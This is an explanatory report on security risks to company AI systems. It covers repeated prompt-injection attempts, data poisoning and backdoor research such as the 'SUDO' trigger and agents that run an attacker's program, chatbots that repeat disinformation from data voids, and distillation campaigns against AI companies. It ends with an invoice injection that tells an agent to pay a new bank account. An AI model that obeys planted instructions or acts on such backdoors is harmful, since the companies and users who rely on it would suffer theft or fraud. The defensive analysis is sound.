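
A thousand attempts is not many. If 50 employees receive the same email and each asks 20 questions that bring it up, the assistant reads it 1,000 times, although the attacker sent only 50 emails. This is why Willison calls a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure. An average error rate is acceptable when errors happen by chance, but an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

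Real attempts are rarely independent, however. The same email sent to the same assistant will often fail for the same reason, so 1,000 copies may count as only a few independent attempts. An attacker who studies each failure and rewrites the message can succeed more often than the table shows. The risk to each company also depends on whether the attempts target one company or many. If the attacker sends one email to each of 1,000 companies, at least one will almost certainly have files stolen, but each company's chance is still 0.5%.

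Repeated attempts can also expose the attacker. David C expects attackers to need practice and advises companies to watch for failed attempts to use an agent's tools. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the company blocks the attacker after 50 attempts, the attacker has had about a 22% chance of succeeding. That is much lower than 99%, but still high if one success could empty a bank account.

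The risk therefore depends on both how often an agent is fooled and what it can do when it is. Some designs check the model's actions outside the model, which remains as easy to fool as before. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) propose one such design in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*. David C advises that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a bad use for a language model.

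## Poisoned data: the 250-document experiment and the Pravda network

An attacker who can't break into a company's AI system may be able to change what it learns or reads, which is called data poisoning. A company can't fully prevent this, because much of the text used to train language models comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025 researchers reported that 250 planted documents could put a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Earlier that year NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, accused a pro-Russian network called Pravda of publishing millions of articles to influence chatbots.

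### How 250 documents changed a model

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the experiment together. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers also called weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text.

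Each poisoned document contained a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, followed by random text. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it in a newly trained model without first turning it into an assistant.

The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but didn't work reliably at any size with 100. The researchers scored each model by how unpredictable its text became after the trigger. A rise of 50 points meant visibly damaged text, and scores for the models with 250 poisoned documents rose by more than 200.

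### Why a fixed count matters more than a percentage

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to plant more poisoned text. The table compares that assumption with the new result. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000.

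| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of it | Documents needed if the attack took 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 154,800 |

One person could produce 250 documents in a day, but 154,800 would be a serious project. If the number of poisoned documents needed also stays fixed for larger models, a bigger training set offers no protection and gives the attacker more places to plant text.

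Anthropic argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that step is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They used archived copies of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% of which had comments. When they replaced real comments in the copies with planted ones, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove poor-quality pages. An attempt on a random page therefore has a 0.13% chance of succeeding, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. An automated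 program could do that, though website owners might well notice. The estimate also depends on one openly published set of filters, and the big AI companies may use stricter ones.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also tested no model above 13 billion parameters and no backdoor that made an agent do something harmful. They did try a few other behaviours. In one test, they fine-tuned two existing chat models, training them further on a smaller set of examples, so that the models would obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the percentage, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

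A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), tested a much more dangerous backdoor, designed to make an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the general training text, then gave each model ordinary, clean training to turn it into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor survived that training. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the malicious command on 92.7% of the test requests, and the smallest (0.6 billion) did so on 13.1%.

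Those percentages count a request as successful if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. A rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%, so that figure doesn't mean the agent obeyed nearly every time. A rate of 8% is still alarming in an agent that handles thousands of requests.

The attack was also far weaker with less poisoned data. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the 4-billion model issued the command on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. These documents were much shorter than the 250 in the gibberish experiment, so the total amount of text was similar, at about 500,000 tokens compared with 420,000. Roughly the same amount of poisoned text therefore produced a reliable backdoor for gibberish but a very unreliable one for a harmful command. The 250-document figure is not a sound estimate of how many documents it takes to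 take over a company's agent.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues tried to make models prefer one brand to another, such as Boeing to Airbus, and found that smaller models kept more of the bias after clean training as assistants. Poisoning raised their largest model's preference for the chosen brand from 52.5% to 71.5%, but after that training it was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. The results may differ because a general preference affects many ordinary answers, which later training can correct, while a backdoor stays inactive during that training because the trigger never appears. Both teams' models were far smaller than leading commercial ones.

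### A network with few human readers

The Pravda network copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and republishes it in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counts 150 sites, while *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a European language model, counts more than 190. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day.

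The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, therefore suspected that the network was writing mainly for machines, a tactic that it and others call "LLM grooming". A developer might collect the articles as training data, or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web to answer a question. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia pages also cite the network. Its claims could therefore enter training data through a more reputable source, since AI developers commonly train on Wikipedia.

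### Why NewsGuard found 33% and other researchers 5%

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reports on NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots. The auditors asked about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time.

Seven months later, the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* published a study with a very different result, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). Of 416 answers from four chatbots, only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source.

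NewsGuard wanted to know how often chatbots would repeat the network's stories, while Alyukov and colleagues wanted to know why chatbots cite the network at all. They used five of NewsGuard's questions, five about equally obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and three about well-known claims that journalists had already debunked. The chatbots never cited Pravda sites when asked about the well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite the network because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a search finds mostly unreliable ones.

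The mix of questions explains little of the gap between the two results. Even if all 21 false answers came from the ten obscure questions, the rate for those would be only 6.6%. The choice of chatbots probably matters more. In the Harvard study, Microsoft's Copilot cited Pravda sites in 28 of its 104 answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did. The wording of the prompts may matter too. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a plain yes or no, and they say NewsGuard designed its prompts to get past safety filters.

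They also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The Decoder's breakdown of the audit doesn't support this, because it lists the 48.2% of answers that debunked the claim separately from the 33.5% that repeated it. But NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't check how it sorted the answers.

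Data voids convincingly explain when the network's articles appear. They are a weaker argument against deliberate manipulation, because a network publishing 10,000 articles a day will fill many gaps whether or not it aims at them. Lawfare argues that accidental and deliberate contamination both occur. Leaked documents from another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, support this. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes plans for imitation Wikipedias meant to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three such sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents are good evidence of intent but don't establish that the plans worked.

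### What researchers measured in 2026

The 2026 results vary just as widely and again depend heavily on the questions. In January, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news, not only Russian ones, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In July, the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them.

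The highest figures come from tests that deliberately targeted data voids, subjects that mainstream media had barely covered. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. An earlier Claude model gave false information in only 3 of 45 answers in NewsGuard's audit of May 2025. The newer model may be worse, but the two figures can't measure a decline because GDI chose data voids as its subjects.

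Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, ran the most informative test, because they knew exactly what they had planted. They found or created 56 data voids, published one web page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page turned up in 31% of the answers, and in 42.3% when it was on a site that search engines could find easily. Sceptical questions helped only slightly. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted material they used or cited.

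Traditional search engines have the same weakness. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots challenged false stories more often than search engines did. But a chatbot turns search results into one confident answer, while a page of the same results, as Guerra and colleagues point out, at least lets the reader see that all the links lead to obscure sites.

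Guerra and colleagues' result applies to pages that a chatbot finds while answering, not to its training data. The Pravda studies also don't establish that the network's articles have changed any model's weights. Search is probably the more pressing problem for a business. If the machine parts maker's assistant looks up a small new supplier, the only page about that supplier may be one that the supplier, or a fraudster, wrote last week.

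### Three ways in

| Entry point | Who controls it | What an attacker needs | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training data | The model's developer | Public text that survives the developer's filters | When the developer trains its next model, perhaps months later |
| A company's fine-tuning data | The company and its contractors | Access to the files, or a job producing them | After the next round of fine-tuning |
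| Documents and memory consulted during use | The company, except for web pages and incoming mail | Something the system will find and read | As soon as the system reads it |

Planting material in general training data can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that about $60 would buy control of 0.01% of a well-known public collection of images. But the attacker can't choose which company will use the resulting model or be sure the effect will survive. A company that rents a model has almost no control over the training data beyond its choice of supplier.

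Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but it lets an attacker target a specific behavior. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those 4,500, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. A dishonest contractor could write 90 examples in a few days. The hackers who stole data from Mercor may have reached fine-tuning data, though nobody has shown that they altered any.

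The easiest way to poison a system is usually through the documents it consults during use. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* also cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question made the system give the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time. The attacker has to get those documents into the collection, which is difficult if it holds only approved contracts and easy if it includes every email the company receives. An agent's memory can be poisoned in a similar way if the agent saves a false statement from an email. Unlike a prompt injection, a poisoned document does not need to contain instructions and can simply be a price list with the wrong discount.

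### How much poisoning is on record

Investigators have apparently not publicly confirmed any case of a state or criminal group poisoning a company's model through its training data. Pustozerova and colleagues found relatively few documented attacks on AI in real operation, compared with a very large academic literature. Reports of "poisoned" AI also don't always refer to training data. OECD's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems*, an automatic summary of CrowdStrike's 2026 report, says that attackers poison AI frameworks. A framework is software, so this sounds closer to the tampering with LiteLLM than to poisoned training data.

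The Pravda network is the closest thing to a case of data poisoning by a state. Its articles have certainly appeared in public chatbots' answers, but probably through web search, and nobody has shown that the network set out to poison a particular company's model.

The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring, because a company with a backdoored model might never find out. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. On the other hand, criminals get paid sooner by stealing training files and demanding a ransom than by secretly changing them.

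### Records of where data came from

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on protecting AI data. They advised organisations to use reliable sources, record where data came from and track every later change. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the company can use these records to find everything the contractor supplied.

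Such records also let a developer leave out bad sources. *TildeOpen LLM* reports removing the Pravda network's sites from the model's training data, along with others under EU sanctions. GDI suggests a similar, continually updated list of sites to exclude for chatbots that search the web. But a blocked publisher can post its material elsewhere. The Decoder reports that after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly, it cited the network's posts on the Russian social network VK instead.

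Good sources can also carry bad material, such as the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' study. Graf and colleagues recommend removing comments or filtering them separately, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what outsiders have added. But a filter must catch nearly everything. If 10,000 of an attacker's documents reach a filter that removes 95% of them, 500 get through, twice as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

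### Signed datasets

The 2025 guidance also recommends digital signatures and hashes, which let a company check that it received exactly the dataset the publisher released. Some public datasets list web addresses and leave users to download the contents. In the $60 attack, an attacker buys expired addresses and puts something else there. A signed list with a hash for each file would expose the change, but companies would also have to reject files that their owners had changed for innocent reasons, so the dataset would slowly shrink.

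But a data supplier could sign 90 poisoned examples without noticing them, just as LiteLLM's pipeline signed a malicious release.

### Who may change the documents

A company has the most control over its own reference documents, so restricting who can edit them is probably the best value of these measures. Suppose 600 employees at the machine parts maker can read and edit the discount policy that its assistant uses. An intruder could change the policy from any of their accounts. If all 600 could still read it but only four could edit it, the intruder would need one of those four accounts.

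This doesn't help with material that outsiders are supposed to send, such as customers' emails. The company can keep that material in a separate collection and have the assistant state which collection an answer came from. A discount that appears only in a customer's email should then look suspicious. An agent's memory needs similar limits because the agent writes to it. Each entry should record its date and source, and a person should have to approve any new payment address or price before the agent can save it.

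### Tests before release

Before switching to a new model or a new set of documents, a company can ask a few hundred questions whose answers it knows and compare the results with the previous version's. This should catch a changed price or a model that has begun to favour one supplier. It is very unlikely to catch a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion possible three-word phrases.

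Hu and colleagues therefore put more weight on checking what an agent does. Whatever the trigger is, the agent must eventually issue the harmful command, and software outside the model can block it or ask a person to approve it. That works for a command that downloads an unknown program, but less well if the backdoor makes an agent add a subtle flaw to the code it writes, since each change may look like an ordinary mistake. Hu and colleagues did not test such a backdoor.

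### Going back to a clean version

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors, but the backdoor in the 2026 agents survived three stages of clean training. A company that discovers poison shouldn't count on further training to remove it. It needs earlier copies of the model, the documents and the agent's memory, stored where an intruder with access to the current versions can't change them.

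The company also has to know how far back to go. Suppose it fine-tunes its model every month, a contractor supplies poisoned examples in March, and someone notices in August. The February model is clean but lacks five months of improvements. If the company recorded where each example came from, it can remove that contractor's work and retrain on the rest. Without those records, it has to discard everything added since February or inspect it by hand. A company that rents its model can return to an older version only if the supplier still offers one, so before signing the contract it should ask how long old versions stay available.

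## Copying AI models: mass querying and espionage against AI companies

A competitor can get much of a model's value by training its own model on the answers, without breaking into the company's systems. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, collected through fake accounts. China says the technique is normal industry practice. A spy or a dishonest employee could take more by copying the model itself, and the leading AI companies reportedly can't yet reliably keep out government hackers.

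### Two ways to copy a model

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all the original's abilities and can train the copy further without the owner's knowledge. But the thief must first break in or find help inside the company, and needs expensive chips to run a large model.

Distillation requires only an account. The distiller never sees the original model's weights, but trains a different model to imitate it. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that stealing a company's technology used to mean breaking into its computers. When a company sells a model as an online service, a competitor can partly clone it by asking it questions.

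### How distillation works

AI developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, calls the original model the teacher and the new one the student in its *Issue Brief* (2026).

1. The distiller picks a skill, such as repairing computer programs, and prepares thousands of questions that require it.
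2. The teacher answers them. The distiller would like its reasoning as well, because worked steps teach a student more than a bare result. Most developers show users only a summary of that reasoning, so distillers try to get the model to reveal the rest.
3. The distiller throws out poor answers and tidies up the others.
4. The student trains on the questions and answers until its own answers resemble the teacher's.

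In another version, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades them. The student then learns from the grades.

Mass querying costs little by the standards of AI development. At the invented prices used earlier for a hijacked account ($5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written), an exchange with 1,000 tokens in and 2,000 out costs 5.5 cents, so sixteen million exchanges would cost $880,000. Long programming sessions would cost several times more, but still far less than training a leading model from scratch.

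The student's ability depends partly on how many answers the distiller collects and how much computing power it has for training. The student usually remains weaker than the teacher. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged that distillers can't reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes, without giving figures, internal research in which distillation helped a model acquire dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects.

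The teacher model's safeguards mostly don't carry over to the student. The student learns from the examples it gets, and a distiller who collects answers to programming questions will collect few refusals. The distiller can add safeguards, but the original developer has no control over that.

### Anthropic's accusation of February 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got access through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

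| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | What led Anthropic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and safe answers to politically sensitive questions | Technical details of the requests, traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, and use of tools and computers | Technical details that matched senior employees' public profiles |
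| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of tools | Technical details of requests and servers, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The three companies used about 24,000 accounts, averaging roughly 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that number in a few weeks, so per-account limits might not have stopped them. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made only about 150,000 of the exchanges, or about 1%, but that many well-chosen answers with the reasoning written out may be worth more than millions of routine ones.

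Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. The case against MiniMax seems strongest. Anthropic was watching while the campaign was still running, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary reseller's customers would probably have switched more gradually.

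As with its report on the Claude Code intrusions, Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish the underlying records. The evidence is stronger on who asked the questions than on what they did with the answers. Anthropic also had a political interest, since it argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

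Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

### Google, the White House and the larger numbers that followed

Eleven days before Anthropic's post, Google had reported similar attempts to copy Gemini. In one campaign, someone sent more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini show its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning.

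Google blamed researchers and private companies around the world and didn't single out China. It also said that in 2025 it had seen no direct attacks on leading AI models by the state-linked groups it tracks. Distillation may therefore be a more widespread commercial problem than the later American statements suggest.

On 23 April Kratsios sent the heads of federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The administration promised to share information with AI companies and to look for ways to hold the distillers accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had approved a bill that would require the government to list the companies responsible and allow the president to impose sanctions. Just Security's *From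 Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports such measures but concedes that the public evidence came from the companies that had been copied, and didn't yet establish how much any Chinese developer depended on distillation.

According to Reuters, Anthropic told US senators in June that operators linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges and said it had stopped campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February.

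That month the NSA, CISA and the FBI went further than Anthropic had, in a joint advisory that names six companies and describes distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy. The agencies may have secret intelligence to support this, but they could also be relying heavily on what American AI companies told them. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but that doesn't mean it ordered them, so it isn't enough to class the six companies as state-linked groups.

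### China's reply and the contract argument

Alibaba didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appear not to have replied publicly to the February accusation. On 9 September China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and without legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used those claims to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote the ministry describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. They also complain that the US agencies offered no evidence.

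In June, Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made a similar argument, telling Chen and Zhang that the accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Anthropic has since named SenseTime as one of the seven companies.

Distillation is common, as China says. Its Commerce Ministry also says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. But several Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that permit many uses, and distilling a model with its owner's permission is different from distilling it against their terms.

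A narrower defence is that even unauthorised distillation is a breach of contract at most. The customer pays for an answer and receives it, nobody breaks into a computer, and the owner still has the model. Export law gives this view some support. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, as saying that querying a model over the internet "is not exporting the model". Anthropic itself complained in February of breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. AI developers also have weak grounds to object on principle, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking.

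The contract argument works well for a company that opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a model on the answers, but badly for the campaigns Anthropic describes. By September Anthropic was reporting that the resellers created accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and often used keys stolen from legitimate companies. That would be fraud even if distillation were harmless, and the victims would include businesses that have never trained a model.

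### Customers' questions sent to another company's model

Another accusation in Anthropic's September report should worry companies that only use AI: that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot reportedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with selected customers.

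In one case, an engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company entered internal code and working passwords or keys belonging to several companies into what seemed to be Kimi. A reseller's fake accounts passed these to Anthropic. Xiaomi, the phone maker, allegedly also replayed its users' conversations through Claude. Many of those users had come through services, popular in Europe and the United States, that route questions to different models.

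Anthropic could see these requests, so it was well placed to detect the practice, but the companies it accuses are its competitors. A company can ask its AI supplier to state in the contract which models and subcontractors will receive its text. The contract won't stop a dishonest supplier, so employees should also leave valid passwords out of their questions.

### Spies and false employees at technology firms

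Intruders still have to break in to get a company's source code, unreleased products or customer list, because querying its AI models will not reveal them. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in June that technology had become the most attacked industry, and that China-linked groups carried out more than 58% of the targeted intrusions by state-linked groups against it.

One of those groups, which CrowdStrike calls Murky Panda, affected more than 340 organisations in the United States with a single campaign of password spraying. In password spraying, an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, so that no account gets enough wrong guesses to lock. CrowdStrike describes the organisations as "impacted", which may include some where no password worked.

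North Korea instead gets false employees hired. A group that CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima invents applicants for remote technical jobs and uses AI to improve their false identities, sometimes placing them through front companies in the United States. These employees don't need to break in, because the company gives them a laptop and a password. In the Binance theft, North Korea's hackers allegedly posed as the employer.

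CrowdStrike attributes 47% of state-linked "interactive" intrusions against technology firms to North Korea's false employees. In an interactive intrusion, a person works inside the victim's systems. China's 58% is a share of targeted intrusions, so the two figures can't be added together. Criminals accounted for 65% of all interactive intrusions against the industry, more than either government. North Korea's false employees accounted for at most 47% of the remaining 35%, or about 16% of the total.

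Most claims about motive are inferences. CrowdStrike headlined its announcement "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", and Adam Meyers, its head of counter-adversary operations, said that China runs espionage as industrial policy. This is plausible, but the announcement doesn't identify any stolen model. Spies may also break into a technology firm to reach its customers, as the ConnectWise attack illustrated, because one supplier may have access to thousands of them. CrowdStrike thinks North Korea's main purpose is to earn money for weapons programmes, though a worker who took the job for the salary could still copy whatever it gives access to.

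An employer can reduce the risk from impostors by meeting remote employees in person before giving them a laptop, or by having someone trustworthy check their identity. This costs a train ticket or a flight, and a well-prepared impostor may still pass. Giving new employees access only to what their first tasks require limits the damage if one does.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels for model weights. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a company's defences should be able to stop.

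| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a dishonest insider |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers, in most of their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states' hackers, in operations they give top priority |

The last two levels differ in how much a government is willing to spend on one target. A government that makes a theft a top priority can recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and use software flaws that nobody else knows about.

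On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, which carries Reuters' account, attributes this to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters couldn't verify it. The report came on the same day as news that hackers had probably used ARTEX against US agencies.

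Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair criticism of the exact security level RAND assigned, because many defences are invisible from outside. But it does little to counter the main finding that Anthropic is highly vulnerable to state hackers. In an August risk report, the company had itself described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who use previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protections, and added that no leading developer could stop them.

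Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that neither had fully reached level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. The ratings describe how well the companies could resist a theft, not whether one has occurred. They still make distillation look less serious than theft, because a state that stole the weights would get the whole model at once, including unreleased versions that outsiders cannot query.

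### Query limits and account checks

A company that only rents a model has no weights to lose. It takes on the risk of copying when it builds or adapts its own model and lets outsiders use it. Google gives the example of a model adapted for financial analysis, which a competitor might query to build a rival product.

Suppose the machine parts maker has fine-tuned a model on 30,000 old repair reports and offers it to customers, who describe a strange noise and get a likely cause. A competitor decides that 20,000 answers would be enough to train an imitation. A model like this is easier to copy than Claude because it handles a smaller range of questions.

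If the company limits each account to 100 questions a day, the competitor needs 200 days to collect the answers with one account. Few honest customers will notice the limit, since a workshop rarely has 100 noises to ask about in a day. But with 50 accounts the competitor needs only four days, so the limit is of little use unless accounts are hard to open.

The parts maker has an advantage over Anthropic because it can require the serial number of a machine it has sold. The competitor would then have to buy or borrow 50 machines, or steal 50 serial numbers. The company can also apply the limit to each customer as a whole, however many employees have accounts. Free trials are the weak point. Anthropic found that distillers most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and tightened its checks on those accounts.

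### Detecting systematic questions

Each of a distiller's questions may look normal on its own. Anthropic looks for large numbers of questions on a few subjects, repeated sentence patterns, and many accounts that act together. A real customer of the parts maker asks about the three machines in its workshop, usually when one has broken down, while a distiller wants to cover all 400 types of machine in the catalogue. An alert for any account that asks about more than 20 types would catch a careless distiller, but a distiller with 50 accounts could assign eight types to each and stay well below the limit.

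The company therefore has to compare accounts for signs that they are connected, such as shared payment cards, similar wording and activity at the same times. Anthropic tries to find out which organisation is behind a group of accounts before it acts, and closing them all at once gives the distiller less chance to adapt. The disruption may still be temporary. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

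Some alarms will be false. A repair firm that services every machine in the catalogue asks much the same questions as someone distilling the model to copy it, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that each method of distillation also has innocent uses. A phone call or an identity check is a better first response than a ban, particularly for a company that would be badly hurt by losing customers.

The company can also make each answer less useful for training, which is why Claude now summarises its reasoning. The parts maker could give the likely fault and the repair without the full diagnosis, though customers may trust such an answer less. Anthropic reports that another Chinese company, Zhipu, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of its Fable model and turned to models with weaker safeguards. A company's defences may therefore work mainly by leading distillers to copy a competitor's model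 instead.

Finally, the terms of use should forbid customers from training competing models on the model's answers. A lawsuit for breach of contract may not worry a distant company that used a false name, but a competitor in the same country has to take it seriously.

### Keeping the weights apart

Limits on questions don't stop someone who can copy the file containing the model's weights. The parts maker should keep the weights on a server separate from the office network, where the program that answers questions can load them but ordinary employees can't download them. Backups and the copies developers make while testing are easy to forget and need the same protection.

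Limiting how much data a server can send helps protect the model on it from being copied. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. If the server sends 10,000 answers of 5 kilobytes on a busy day, it sends only 50 megabytes. With a cap of 200 megabytes a day, copying the model over the network would take 80 days, long enough for someone to notice.

The cap on outgoing data works less well if the company fine-tuned the model by training a small add-on file, as many do. A thief could copy out a 100-megabyte add-on within a day and combine it with the original model, if that model is freely available. The company then has to rely more on controlling who can read the file.

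The 30,000 repair reports need the same protection, since a competitor who stole them could fine-tune its own model without querying the company's. They are probably also easier to steal, because few people need to open a file of weights, while the reports may be in a shared folder that every service technician uses.

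## Defending a company AI agent: a worked example

Suppose the machine parts maker lets an AI agent handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads the emails, checks each invoice against the contract and prepares the payment. The company gets 400 invoices a month from about 300 suppliers. One supplier, a foundry, has just billed it €48,000 for castings.

An attacker has broken into the foundry's mailbox and added hidden text to the invoice. In it, the attacker claims that the foundry has changed banks, gives a new account number, and tells the agent to update its records and pay today. This is a prompt injection like EchoLeak, except that the attacker wants money instead of files. If the agent obeys and no other safeguard stops the payment, the company pays the attacker and may not find out until the foundry sends a reminder.

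### A better-trained model and a filter

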